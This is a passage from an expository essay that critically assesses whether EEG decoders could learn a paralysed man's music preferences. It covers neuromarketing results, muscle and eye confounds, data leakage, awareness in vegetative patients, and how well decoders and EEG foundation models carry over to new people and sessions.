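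Box-office takings were associated with gamma power instead. In its own account of the research, Rotterdam School of Management (2015) reports that gamma did not correlate with individual preference. The same students watching the same trailers thus produced one signal related to their own taste and another related to ticket sales. Using gamma to choose a film for one of these students might have picked a hit, but there would have been no particular reason to expect that student to enjoy it.

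The gamma result has held up better than most in this field. Powell's *Can Brain Waves Predict Box Office Movie Success?* describes a 2024 re-analysis by the same group, covering 188 people and 161 trailers in five datasets. The researchers tested alpha, beta, theta and gamma power, frontal alpha asymmetry and inter-subject correlation. Only gamma consistently predicted box office takings. Powell associates gamma with understanding and suggests that successful trailers are easy to follow. This is a guess, but it would explain why gamma can forecast takings without tracking individual taste, since people often understand what a film is about and still don't want to see it.

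In a study by Veillette and colleagues, participants' EEG also predicted which projects would reach their funding target on Kickstarter, with a peak AUC of 0.552 about 230 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but their decisions predicted it no better than chance (AUC 0.50). To check whether a simple visual feature could explain the EEG result, the researchers ran the pictures through an image-recognition network. No single feature it extracted separated funded from unfunded projects.

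This finding about markets is impressive but discouraging for anyone who needs individual labels. Participants' choices were essentially unrelated to market outcomes, so even a perfect market forecast would have revealed almost nothing about what a given participant wanted to fund.

A small model shows how a good forecast of the public can come from recordings that say little about any one person. Write the EEG response of listener i to track j as

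$$x_{ij} = m_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here m is the track's general appeal, d is the difference between that appeal and this listener's own taste, and e is noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three parts are independent and have variances of 1, 3 and 26. One listener's response then has a correlation of 0.18 with the track's general appeal. Averaging over 30 listeners divides the variances of d and e by 30, which raises the correlation to 0.71.

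Averaging EEG across people predicts sales fairly well because it mostly cancels out personal taste, but the man's labels are supposed to record his personal taste. To measure that, the system would have to average his EEG over repeated hearings of each track. Under the same assumptions, 30 hearings of each track would raise the correlation between his EEG and his own liking from 0.37 to 0.91. But he might be tired of the track by then. Hakim and colleagues stopped at three viewings partly because they expected people to lose interest.

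Davis and colleagues found signs of shared taste in individual participants' brain responses. They used each participant's responses to faces that person had never picked, and tried to distinguish the faces most popular with the rest of the group from the least popular. This worked for 13 of the 25 people who had enough suitable faces, with an average AUC of 0.60 across all 25. The researchers conclude that brain responses can contradict what people report about their preferences. They also offer a milder explanation, in which someone recognises a face as conventionally attractive but doesn't find it attractive personally.

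The EEG could also be showing degrees of liking that the task gave people no way to report, which would not contradict their choices. Picking a face is a yes-or-no decision, so a face that just missed being picked counts the same as one the person found ugly, and popular faces are more likely to be near misses. If so, the EEG would provide useful information about the individual, but the experiment can't separate this from the recognition of other people's taste. The difference matters for the man because a system that detected his recognition of a famous, widely loved piano piece could keep playing it to him although he had never cared for it.

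Leeuwis, Pistone and colleagues report in *A Sound Prediction* that neural synchrony, the similarity of different listeners' brain responses, predicts how often people stream a piece of music online. Synchrony is a useful measure of how strongly a track engages its listeners as a group. But someone with unusual taste could respond differently from everyone else and still enjoy the music, and brain damage could make a patient's EEG differ for reasons unrelated to the music.

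Popularity can still help as a first guess. If the man likes most of what other people like, a player that starts with popular tracks will often please him. But streaming counts already show which tracks are popular. To add anything, EEG would have to identify the tracks on which his taste differs from other people's, and success at predicting popularity is no evidence that it can do this.

### Improving on a questionnaire

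Neuromarketing researchers often argue that people don't know or won't say what they really want, and that brain recordings can reveal it. To support this, a study has to show that adding EEG to what people say improves predictions. In the experiment by Hakim and colleagues, the questionnaire alone separated favourite from least favourite products with 64.4% accuracy, and EEG and questionnaire together reached 68.5%. Judging by an earlier review, Hakim and Levy's *A gateway to consumers' minds*, that was at the high end of comparable attempts. The gain of four percentage points was statistically significant but small. With 31 people and two products each, it amounts to between two and three more correct predictions out of 62.

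The researchers report a larger gain for ranking all six products. They measured error in places on the ranking, using root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Adding EEG cut the error in predicting each person's own ranking by 20%. It also helped to predict the ranking given by 172 people who watched the commercials online, and a ranking based on YouTube views, likes, dislikes and comments. The last column of the table gives the approximate error of a program that predicts third place for every product, regardless of the data.

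| Ranking to predict | Error with questionnaire | Error with questionnaire and EEG | Error when always answering "third" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own | 2.39 | 1.91 | 1.78 |
| Online viewers' | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| YouTube's | 2.04 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Always answering "third" gives a low error because it is never wrong by more than three places, but it would be useless for choosing a product. The models with EEG contained real information, since the best of them did clearly better on people's own rankings than models trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had an error of about 2.4. But their errors were still so large that the 20% improvement is little evidence that a system would put the right product first. The improvement was also measured against a very weak questionnaire model. Its error of 2.39 was hardly better than that of the models trained on shuffled labels, and a different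 model using the same questionnaire answers reached 2.28.

Other attempts to improve on self-report have had mixed results. Hakim and colleagues report that in 2015 Venkatraman and colleagues recorded EEG from 129 electrodes, but the recordings did not improve on traditional measures in predicting how sales respond to advertising. Of the seven earlier studies that Hakim and colleagues list as the most influential, five fitted a model without testing it on held-out data. Such a model can look accurate because it has fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Most of these samples were small, and about thirty participants is typical for the field.

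Researchers also have many ways to analyse the same recording. Boksem (2015) explains in *Can brain responses to movie trailers predict success?* that he and Smidts examined all the data for correlations with preference, rather than starting from a signal they expected to predict choice. Hakim and colleagues count 100 frequency bands in that analysis. A search this wide is a reasonable way to find candidate signals, but it is likely to turn up some by chance, so the best evidence comes from repeating the test on new people. Gamma activity predicted box-office takings again in such a test, at least when the group that first reported the link ran it. That result does not confirm the link between beta activity and individual preference, which is the one the man would need.

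Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Boksem says neuromarketing companies want this kind of evidence, but according to Hakim and colleagues, these companies often release neither the data behind their predictions nor their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how often the predictions fail. Academic groups have been more open, and Hakim and colleagues published their data and code. They also hope modest results like theirs will lead the industry to temper its claims that it can read people's thoughts.

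Even the studies with favourable results scored their decoders against preferences that people had deliberately expressed. Hakim and colleagues used repeated choices between products, Boksem and Smidts used the students' own rankings, and Welter and colleagues used grades. EEG can add a little to a questionnaire about commercials when the aim is to predict a later choice, but none of these experiments shows that it is better than asking the person to choose. If the man can answer yes or no to "this one again?", even slowly, his answer is the same kind of evidence these studies used to score their decoders. If he can't answer at all, his preference would have to be predicted from EEG without a questionnaire.

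## What else could a decoder be reading?

A decoder can predict a choice correctly without detecting any enjoyment. A healthy volunteer who likes a track may smile, let their eyes rest or get ready to press the "like" button, and each of these changes the voltage on the scalp. The sound also drives the brain's hearing areas whether or not the listener likes it. Something that varies with liking, and that the decoder may be using instead, is called a confound. Some confounds do little harm in a shopping study, because a smile is good evidence that someone likes the candy. But the paralysed man can't smile, so a decoder that depends on smiles would be useless to him.

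### Muscle

Electrodes on the scalp pick up electricity from contracting muscles as well as from the brain. According to *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, the chewing muscle is most active at around 50 to 60 Hz and the muscle that wrinkles the brow at 30 to 40 Hz, and activity from both extends down to about 15 Hz. This muscle activity therefore overlaps with the beta and gamma bands, which several of the results on film trailers and readers' satisfaction rely on.

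To measure how much of an ordinary EEG comes from muscle, researchers need recordings of the same person with and without working muscles. A laboratory at Flinders University in Australia made such recordings with healthy volunteers, two at first and eventually six, many of them colleagues. Anaesthetists paralysed the volunteers, who stayed awake on a ventilator, for about an hour. For the first part of that time, a tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so that the volunteers could still signal.

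*Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 50 and 100 Hz, muscle power was five to 200 times brain power over much of the scalp. Only the top of the head and frequencies below about 20 Hz were relatively clean. If muscle contributes 20 units of gamma power at an electrode near the temple and the brain contributes one, a 5% rise in muscle power changes the recording as much as a doubling of the brain's gamma power.

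Software can remove some of the muscle activity. When Pope and colleagues compared cleaned recordings with recordings from paralysed people, the better methods had made beta usable at most electrodes, but gamma was still heavily contaminated. They got much better results with the Laplacian, which compares each electrode with those around it to estimate the current flowing out through the scalp at that point. Near the top of the head, it left very little muscle activity even at 100 Hz. But they used about 115 electrodes and advise starting with at least 64, so a four-electrode headband across the forehead could not use the Laplacian. They also suggest suspecting muscle whenever power increases at frequencies above 25 Hz, and assuming it if the increase is larger farther from the top of the head.

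By that rule, the gamma difference that Park and colleagues found between satisfied and dissatisfied readers is doubtful, since it appeared over the right frontotemporal area, close to the jaw and brow muscles. Hakim and colleagues placed most of their electrodes on the forehead. Even the gamma activity that forecasts box-office takings could come partly from viewers' facial muscles. If so, it would forecast takings just as well but be less useful for someone whose face doesn't move.

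Emotion researchers disagree about how seriously muscle activity contaminates EEG signals. In *Implicit measurement of emotional experience and its dynamics*, high-frequency activity distinguished happy and disgusting videos from the others, mainly at the edges of the scalp. The researchers suspect that viewers clenched their jaws in disgust and relaxed them when happy. By contrast, *High-Frequency Electroencephalographic Activity in Left Temporal Area Is Associated with Pleasant Emotion* reports more high-frequency activity during pleasant clips. It argues that muscle is an unlikely source because tension should accompany unpleasant clips and appear on both sides of the head. Park and colleagues also argued that muscle tension should appear on both sides. One-sided activity is some evidence against a muscle source, but smiles also tense muscles and are often lopsided.

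*Affection of facial artifacts caused by micro-expressions on electroencephalography signals* recorded 68 students and found that even slight facial movements affected 11.5% of EEG signals, or 3.7% after cleaning. The method detected EEG changes that followed facial movements, so it would probably miss the effect of a jaw that stayed tense throughout a clip.

In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) used the Flinders recordings to train classifiers to distinguish normal wakefulness from deep sedation, during which the volunteers were also paralysed. Classifiers that used gamma power or signal complexity were almost perfect on people they had not been trained on. The researchers then tested them on recordings of the same volunteers awake but paralysed, which removed the muscle signal. The gamma classifier classified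 1% of the five-second stretches as coming from an aware person, and the complexity classifier classified none that way. A classifier that used alpha power got 93% right, although with only six people the confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%.

An emotion decoder could fail in the same way. If volunteers smile at the tracks they like, it may learn to treat tension in the cheeks as pleasure, and then label every track as disliked when the listener cannot smile. Tests on healthy people would never reveal this fault. The alpha result suggests that paralysis need not ruin a decoder that relies on slower rhythms. Developers can check for this by training a second decoder only on electrodes over the facial muscles. If the second decoder does as well as the EEG decoder, there is little reason to think the EEG decoder is using brain activity.

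### Eyes, hands and attention

The front of the eyeball is positively charged relative to the back, so every glance shifts the voltage at nearby electrodes. The muscles that move the eyes also produce electrical activity, which peaks at around 65 Hz. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* notes that the brow muscle can also produce short bursts during eye movements. If volunteers look around more during dull tracks, a decoder can learn to detect boredom from their eye movements. This cue would be missing in the completely locked-in state and much reduced in people who can only look up and down.

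Researchers can record eye movements with separate electrodes and test whether those recordings alone predict the label. For *Emotion-Related Consciousness Detection in Patients With Disorders of Consciousness*, Pan, Xie and colleagues (2018) recorded eye movements while patients watched clips of people laughing and crying, so they could remove this activity from the EEG. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, removing eye and muscle activity reduced the successful decoders' accuracy only slightly, but those decoders used averaged voltages, and averaging already suppresses most fast muscle activity.

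A decoder could also be reading signals from a button press. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) recorded 98 people doing mental tasks and found that gamma power was higher in tasks that required them to move their limbs or eyes, but did not depend on how hard the task was. In four paralysed volunteers, mental tasks made no significant difference to gamma. The brain also prepares a movement before it begins, usually with more activity on the side opposite the hand. If the right key always means "like" and the left key "dislike", a decoder could learn which hand a volunteer is about to use. Swapping the keys halfway through makes this cue unreliable, but it is better to wait until the EEG segment has ended before telling volunteers which key means "like".

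Attention is harder to separate from liking, because people attend to what they like. They also attend to what is new, strange or relevant to their task, as in the experiment where people counted attractive faces. Pan and colleagues asked patients to count the laughing clips in half the trials and the crying clips in the other half, so a decoder that detected only counting could not distinguish laughter from crying.

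A decoder trained on people's favourite music might learn to detect familiarity rather than preference, because people usually know their favourite tracks well. It could then undervalue anything new. Researchers can reduce this risk by using unfamiliar music and playing every track equally often before the test.

### The sound itself

If most of the liked tracks in the training data are loud, a decoder can do well by detecting loudness. Pan and colleagues matched their clips of laughing and crying for overall brightness and sound power, which removes the simplest cues. But the sounds still differ in rhythm and pitch, and further matching would eventually make them unrecognizable as laughing and crying.

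*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) shows how such differences can mislead. Its decoders could tell with 84% accuracy whether a participant had been given a whole word or a single speech sound, so any comparison in which one class contained more words could look like successful speech decoding. A statistically significant effect of 2.9 percentage points above chance disappeared when the researchers kept only the seven single sounds.

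A simple control is to train a program on the audio file without any EEG. If the program predicts the volunteers' ratings as well as the EEG decoder does, the EEG has added nothing. The same check works for language models, using the text alone. A stronger control uses tracks that divide listeners. If half of them love a track and half hate it, the sound is the same for everyone, so a decoder that separates the two groups must be using something about the listeners, though this could still be muscle activity from smiling rather than brain activity.

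A decoder can also exploit material that appears in both the training and test data. *CoupleFlow* (2026) studies decoders that identify which of several speakers a listener is attending to. Many earlier tests held out whole trials, but the stories in those trials also appeared in the training data, so *CoupleFlow* also tested decoders on stories that were absent from it. A music experiment should likewise keep all hearings of a track in either the training set or the test set, as Hakim and colleagues did with their commercials.

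### Slow drift and data leakage

Scalp voltage also changes for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Electrode gel dries, skin sweats and people gradually tire. Recordings made seconds apart therefore resemble each other more than recordings made half an hour apart, which can produce impressive but false results.

Suppose an experiment shows twenty one-minute film clips, ten funny and ten sad, in random order, and the voltage at one electrode rises by a microvolt per clip. The researchers cut each clip's EEG into 60 one-second segments, then randomly assign 80% of the segments to the training set and the rest to the test set. For a test segment from the seventh clip, which is funny, the training set contains about 48 other segments from the same clip, all at about 7 microvolts and all labelled "funny". A decoder that copies the label of the most similar training segments will be right almost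 every time, though it has learned nothing about amusement. If the researchers hold out the whole seventh clip, the most similar segments come from the sixth and eighth clips, whose labels are unrelated to the seventh's, and the advantage disappears.

Sharing information between training and test data in this way is called data leakage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, describe the shortcut as two steps. The decoder works out which stretch of the recording a segment came from, and then which label belongs to that stretch. For clips c,

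$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{EEG}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{label} \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{EEG})$$

Neither step requires a brain. Xu and colleagues showed this by putting EEG caps on ten watermelons. They recorded each melon for over an hour and labelled the recordings as if they came from DEAP, an emotion experiment in which people watched 40 one-minute music videos. A simple network could tell which of the 40 "videos" a segment came from 97% of the time. They did the same with recordings of people who had been listening to speech rather than watching the videos.

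*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on the real DEAP recordings, using the viewers' own ratings of how pleasant they felt.

| Recording | Chance | Accuracy with segments of a trial on both sides | Accuracy with whole trials held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelons, made-up emotion labels (Xu and colleagues) | 25% | 89% | 25% |
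| People hearing speech, made-up emotion labels (Xu and colleagues) | 25% | 74% | About chance |
| People watching music videos, real ratings (Khan and colleagues) | 50% | Nearly 100% | About 52% |

The last row is discouraging because DEAP closely resembles the problem of the two tracks. With whole videos held out, the decoder did barely better than chance at telling whether the viewer's feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. That decoder was basic, and another of Khan and colleagues' analyses reached about 59% after allowing for unequal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant trials. Even so, the recordings seem to contain far less information about valence than published accuracies suggest.

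Many published accuracies come from tests with this kind of flaw. Khan and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that used DEAP and judged that 58 had split segments of the same trial between training and testing. About 87% of the papers had either this error or at least one of three others. Some papers used the test data to choose EEG features or decoder settings, which can raise accuracy even when there is no emotion to detect. When settings were chosen this way for recordings from a watermelon with random labels, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 77.6%. Some of Khan and colleagues' judgments may be wrong, because only eight papers provided links to code or models and most had to be judged from their descriptions.

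*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data by session, block or person, and using only the training data to choose features. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) found large differences in how emotion studies split their data, so readers cannot compare two studies' accuracies without checking how each split was made.

Holding out whole clips doesn't always stop a decoder from using drift. In a block design, clips with the same label are shown together. If ten funny clips come first and ten sad ones follow, the sixth and eighth clips are funny like the seventh, so a decoder can use drift to infer the seventh clip's label even if none of its segments are in the training set. The best-known dispute about block designs concerns a study in which Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 50 pictures from each of 40 object categories, one category at a time. They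 reported that a network could identify the category from half a second of EEG with 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

For *Training on the test set?* (early version 2018, journal version 2021), Li, Johansen and colleagues reanalysed those recordings and made new ones. The released code gave about 93% accuracy on the original data, but decoders did no better than chance on a person whose recordings they had not been trained on. Decoders given a single millisecond of signal still scored over 90%, which is hard to explain as recognition of a picture. When the researchers mixed the categories within each block, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave each mixed block a label unrelated to what the viewer saw, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

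In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that slow drift had inflated the original figure. After filtering out the drift, they still got about 50% accuracy, and they argued that drift could explain very little of this. If drift were the main cause, a decoder should be able to tell which category came just before or after a blank screen, but it did only slightly better than chance. They criticized Li and colleagues for recording more than 23 minutes without breaks, which they said had made viewers inattentive and left little in the EEG except drift.

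Long sessions probably did make the drift worse. But Palazzo and colleagues also got chance results when they mixed the categories in a shorter session, so neither group showed that it could identify the pictures without the blocks. Filtering doesn't fully solve the problem either, since one of Li and colleagues' networks could still recover the arbitrary block labels far more often than chance after filtering. The watermelon results show that drift can produce a result as impressive as the original, but not how much drift contributed to the original.

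If the man hears rock on Mondays and piano on Tuesdays, a decoder could get every label right by recognising the day. A system that learns his taste should therefore mix rock and piano within each session and test on sessions it hasn't used for training.

### The dispute over awareness in vegetative patients

Similar statistical problems led to a disagreement about whether some patients were conscious. In 2011, Cruse and colleagues asked patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine moving a hand or their toes. The study's classifier distinguished the two tasks with 61% to 78% accuracy, according to *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG* (Mangia, Pirini and colleagues, 2014). If the patients were following the instruction, they were aware. In 2013, Goldfine and colleagues objected that the tasks were difficult and that the result depended on certain statistical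 assumptions. They reanalyzed the data with a method that avoided those assumptions and found no evidence of awareness.

One such assumption is that trials are independent, which is risky when the instructions come in blocks. A hundred trials in ten blocks may contain little more information than ten separate trials. A safer test shuffles the labels of whole blocks and counts how often a shuffled order does as well as the real one. But this test is weak when there are few blocks. With three blocks for each of two tasks, there are only 20 orders, and swapping the two labels throughout does as well as the real order, so even a perfect result gives p = 2/20, or 0.10. With four blocks for each task, the best possible result is p = 2/70, or about 0.03. So a strict reanalysis of a short recording can miss a patient who is following instructions.

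Cruse and colleagues defended their conclusions. According to Mangia and colleagues, Cruse's group had also obtained similar accuracy in a second study with only four electrodes. This makes a chance result less likely, but it can't settle the argument about assumptions if the second analysis relies on the same ones. Goldfine and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt the original evidence, though they did not show that the patients were unaware.

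Mangia and colleagues agreed with Cruse about the difficulty of the tasks and used them in their own study, where patients imagined moving a hand for yes and a foot for no. Five patients, one of them fully conscious, averaged 92% correct answers, compared with 81% for five healthy volunteers. Both figures may be too high. The researchers asked each question several times and held out one repetition at a time for testing, so the training data could include the same question with the same answer. If a question about a relative stirred the same memory each time, the decoder might have been identifying the question rather than the imagined movement. Mangia and colleagues acknowledge that emotions and memories may have contributed to the EEG.

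### At the bedside

Patients also have confounds that healthy volunteers rarely have, such as medication. In the Flinders recordings, sedation with propofol increased alpha power, most clearly at the front of the head, where researchers measure frontal asymmetry. *Processed EEG Artifacts and Pitfalls* reports that muscle relaxants can lower the readings of EEG-based anaesthesia monitors even in people who are awake, while drugs that reverse the paralysis often raise them. Ordinary painkilling doses of opioids have little effect.

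Pan and colleagues accepted only patients who were taking no drugs that act on the brain and had not been sedated in the previous 48 hours. This is sensible in an experiment, but a device for everyday use can't exclude everyone who needs medication. It could record the time of each dose and play both kinds of music equally often before and after it.

Drowsiness can look like a reaction to music, especially if the piano piece puts the man to sleep. Pan and colleagues discarded trials in which a patient kept their eyes closed for five seconds, coughed, or otherwise moved continuously. Closed eyes are a poor guide to drowsiness in someone who cannot control their eyelids, so researchers would need to look for signs of sleep in the EEG.

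Pain can make the label wrong even when the decoder detects the feeling correctly. Suppose nurses turn a patient at three o'clock, his shoulder hurts for the next half hour, and the system usually plays piano music then. The system could detect that he feels bad and wrongly record it as dislike of the piano. Playing each track at different times would help, as would recording his EEG during silence to find out how he feels without music.

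A seizure can produce large rhythmic waves in the EEG, and paralysis may hide any outward sign of it. A clinician who can recognize seizures in EEG should therefore check the recordings before anyone uses them as labels. Bedside equipment also adds signals. Mains electricity causes interference at 50 or 60 Hz, in the middle of the gamma band, and a ventilator can move the head slightly with every breath.

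Researchers can test for many of these problems by running the whole session with the loudspeaker disconnected. The software still runs the rock and piano tracks on the usual schedule, the nurses come and go, and the ventilator stays on. If the decoder still finds a difference between the two tracks, it isn't responding to the music. They could also put the cap on a watermelon beside the bed. Since a watermelon has no brain activity, this would show how much of the difference comes from the equipment alone.

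## Does a decoder carry over to another person, another day or a cheaper headset?

The paralysed man can't confirm what he feels, so a decoder for him would have to learn mostly from other people. It would also have to keep working from one day to the next. It might have to work with a small headset too, because few carers have time to fit a 64-electrode cap before every playlist. In a cross-subject test, researchers train a decoder on some people's recordings and test it on someone else's. In a cross-session test, they train it on one day's recordings and test it on another's. Accuracy usually falls in both kinds of test, sometimes to chance.

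### Four moods and four melodies

The drop in accuracy can be steep, as an experiment with music shows. Bouyam, Siribunyaphat and colleagues (2026), in *Electroencephalography-Based Emotion Recognition Using Auditory Stimulation for Affective Brain–Computer Interfaces*, recorded EEG from 25 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 23, using 19 electrodes. Each volunteer watched eight videos, two for each of four moods (happy, calm, frightened and sad). After each video, they heard four ten-second melodies, three times each. The decoder had to identify the mood the video had induced from the EEG recorded during the melodies. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

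When the researchers trained and tested on the same person, the best decoder was right 88% of the time. On unseen people, accuracy was between 23% and 30%. The highest average in the paper's results table is 29%, the best of 20 combinations of features and classifiers, so its small lead over chance may be luck.

The results seem to come from 15 people rather than 25. Eight videos with 12 melodies each make 96 recordings per person, and the paper reports 1,440 in total, enough for 15 people. If so, each cross-subject decoder was trained on data from only 14 people.

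Bouyam and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between people, for example in hearing, musical preference and brain activity. This is plausible, but the experiment allows another explanation, because the volunteers saw the happy and calm videos on one day and the frightening and sad ones on another. A decoder that detected only the day, perhaps because the cap sat slightly differently, could always separate pleasant moods from unpleasant ones. Choosing at random between the two remaining moods would then make it right 50% of the time.

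Slow drift could explain the rest. The researchers cut each recording into three overlapping five-second segments and used ten-fold cross-validation. If they assigned segments to folds at random, the training data would usually include a segment that shared half its signal with the test segment. Neither the day nor the drift would help with a new person, so a decoder that relied on them would also do well within a person and fail on strangers. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers would have to induce both pleasant and unpleasant moods on every day and test the decoder on a day left out of training.

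The melodies can't explain the 88%, because the same four followed every video. But the label described the mood left by the video, so a cheerful melody after a sad video counted as sad. A music player would need to detect the listener's reaction to the music itself.

Bouyam and colleagues also calibrated the decoders with some of the new person's recordings. One decoder used wavelet features, which describe how the strength of different rhythms changes over time. Another used connectivity, or how closely the signals at pairs of electrodes rise and fall together, along with a method that aligns the new person's data with everyone else's.

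| Share of the new person's data used for calibration | Length of those recordings | Accuracy with wavelet features | Accuracy with connectivity and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28% | 24% |
| 25% | 4 minutes | 40% | 62% |
| 50% | 8 minutes | 53% | 70% |
| 75% | 12 minutes | 70% | 77% |

Four minutes of EEG is little data for a rise from 24% to 62%, although the videos and rests needed to collect it take much longer. A quarter of the data is equivalent to two of the eight videos, and two videos cover at most two of the four moods, so the researchers probably drew the calibration data from all the videos, including those they tested on. If so, the decoder could also have learned what that person's EEG looked like on each day and during each video. Calibration also requires labels, which the man can't confirm.

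### Film clips and personal ratings

Decoders have done much better on unseen people in some public datasets. In SEED, 15 people wearing 62 electrodes watched film clips meant to make them feel positive, negative or neutral. *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026) describes a larger dataset, FACED, as recordings of 123 people who watched 28 clips covering nine categories, such as anger, tenderness and joy.

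*Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 89% accuracy on SEED for unseen people, compared with 33% for guessing. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) reports about 93%, apparently on an easier two-class version of SEED. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) reports about 58% on FACED, compared with 11% for guessing, with a decoder trained on 80 people and tested on 23 others.

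These accuracies are high, but in both datasets the labels are assigned to film clips, and everyone watched the same clips. When researchers hold out a person, the decoder has still seen other people's responses to every clip in the test. It can learn which pattern of brain activity goes with a particular noisy comedy, and that the comedy is labeled positive. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) tests for this by holding out people and clips together. Accuracy can drop somewhat even when the labels are meaningless, so the paper also measures the drop with shuffled labels.

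Recognising the clip helps a decoder less in DEAP, where the labels are the viewers' own ratings, because the same video can count as pleasant for one viewer and unpleasant for another. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose EEG models on people they had not been trained on, using all three datasets and EEG-SVRec, a dataset of people's reactions to short videos of the kind that apps recommend.

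| Dataset | Source of the label | Chance | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Film clip | 33% | 54% |
| FACED | Film clip | 11% | 48% |
| DEAP, pleasant or unpleasant | Viewer's own rating | 50% | 53% |
| EEG-SVRec | Viewer's own reaction | 50% | 51% |

The models do well above chance when the label is set by the clip, but hardly better than chance when it comes from the viewer. Preference labels come from the viewer, which suggests the models may work poorly for the man's music player. The datasets also differ in other ways that might explain the gap. For example, one-minute music videos may stir weaker feelings than film scenes.

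Differences between people don't fully explain the DEAP result. When Lu and colleagues added other trials from the test participants to the training data, the models still scored only 50% to 53% on valence. The researchers trained one classifier for everybody, so it could have missed a pattern peculiar to one viewer. But if EEG showed each person's feelings clearly, just in different patterns, adding those trials would probably have improved the scores somewhat.

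One model scored 59% on recordings of people listening to music when none of those people were in its training data. It scored 48% when the training data included the people being tested, which should be easier, so the 59% is weak evidence that the model carries over to new people.

Accuracy can also look good because one answer is more common than the other. In DREAMER, a dataset of 23 people, a decoder that always answered "pleasant" would be right 61% of the time, according to *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026). Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy for each class:

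$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of pleasant trials correct} + \text{share of unpleasant trials correct}\right)$$

A decoder that always answers "pleasant" scores 50% on balanced accuracy. One decoder the paper discusses got 66% ordinary accuracy on unseen people but 60% balanced accuracy. Given how common each class is, those two figures imply it recognised about 85% of the pleasant trials and only 35% of the unpleasant ones. In a music player, such a decoder would miss most of the tracks the man disliked.

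Averages also hide large differences between individuals. On SEED, one participant's accuracy was above 98% while others' were much lower. On FACED, methods that align one person's data with another's improved results for most test participants, but not all. Researchers can identify the exceptions because they have those participants' labels. They would have no such labels for the man, so they would not know whether alignment had improved his results.

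Some brain responses carry over well to new people. *EEGFaceSem* (2026) decoded single responses to images with an AUC of 0.77 on unseen people, and adapting the decoder to each person raised this only to 0.81. A brief response at a known moment seems to vary less between people than the EEG of a mood that lasts for minutes.

### Models pretrained on thousands of hours

Lu and colleagues tested EEG foundation models. Developers first train each model on large amounts of EEG without emotion labels, typically by hiding parts of a recording and having the model fill them in. They then use a smaller set of labelled recordings to adapt the model to a task. They hope the model learns what EEG looks like in general, so that each new task needs fewer labels.

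*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 EEG foundation models with 25 conventional models on 57 tasks. The foundation models won on most tasks, and pretraining helped all ten models that the researchers also trained from scratch for comparison. The average gain from pretraining was 8.2% with all the labelled data, but only 0.4% with 2% of it. The man has almost no labelled data, which is the situation where pretraining helped least.

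More pretraining data helped with new people. When Chen and colleagues kept one model's design fixed and increased its pretraining from 600 to 30,000 hours, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points on unseen people, compared with 6.7 points in tests within the same people. The 4.2-point gain is modest for fifty times as much data. It is also an average over many tasks, such as sleep staging and imagined movement, and only two of the 57 tasks concern emotion.

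The two benchmarks led to different conclusions about what makes a model better. Lu and colleagues found that larger models ranked higher and that hours of training data mattered little, while Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Chen's result on training hours is more convincing because their test changed only the amount of data, whereas comparisons between existing models mix up size, design and training data.

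Lu and colleagues kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output, which may understate what the models can do. Many of the models did better when the researchers retrained them fully for a task. The results still show that a developer can't adapt a general EEG model with a few labels from volunteers and expect it to recognise what a stranger likes.

### Another day

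SEED's participants came back for three sessions, so researchers can train a decoder on one day and test it on another. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* reports about 88% accuracy in this test, no worse than its figure for unseen people. On SEED-IV, a related dataset with four emotions, accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%, depending on the sessions. These results look much better than those of Mari and colleagues, whose pain decoders fell to chance after six weeks. Film scenes lasting minutes are stronger material than photographs, but SEED's sessions also reused the same 15 clips. This kind of stability could therefore help a music player recognise familiar tracks, but not judge new ones.

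Psychologists measure the stability of a single signal by its test–retest reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Hakim and colleagues' correlation of 0.27 between frontal alpha power in two viewings of a commercial is a low reliability. If the two viewings differed only through random noise, averaging k viewings would raise the reliability from r to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

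With a reliability of 0.27 for a single viewing, it would take 11 viewings to reach 0.8, a common standard for research. Ranking the commercials within each round gave a correlation of 0.54, and at that level four viewings would be enough. A single measurement with a reliability of 0.27 also cannot correlate above about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) with how much someone truly likes the commercial. But viewers may have felt differently the second time, so some of the instability could be in their feelings rather than in the EEG.

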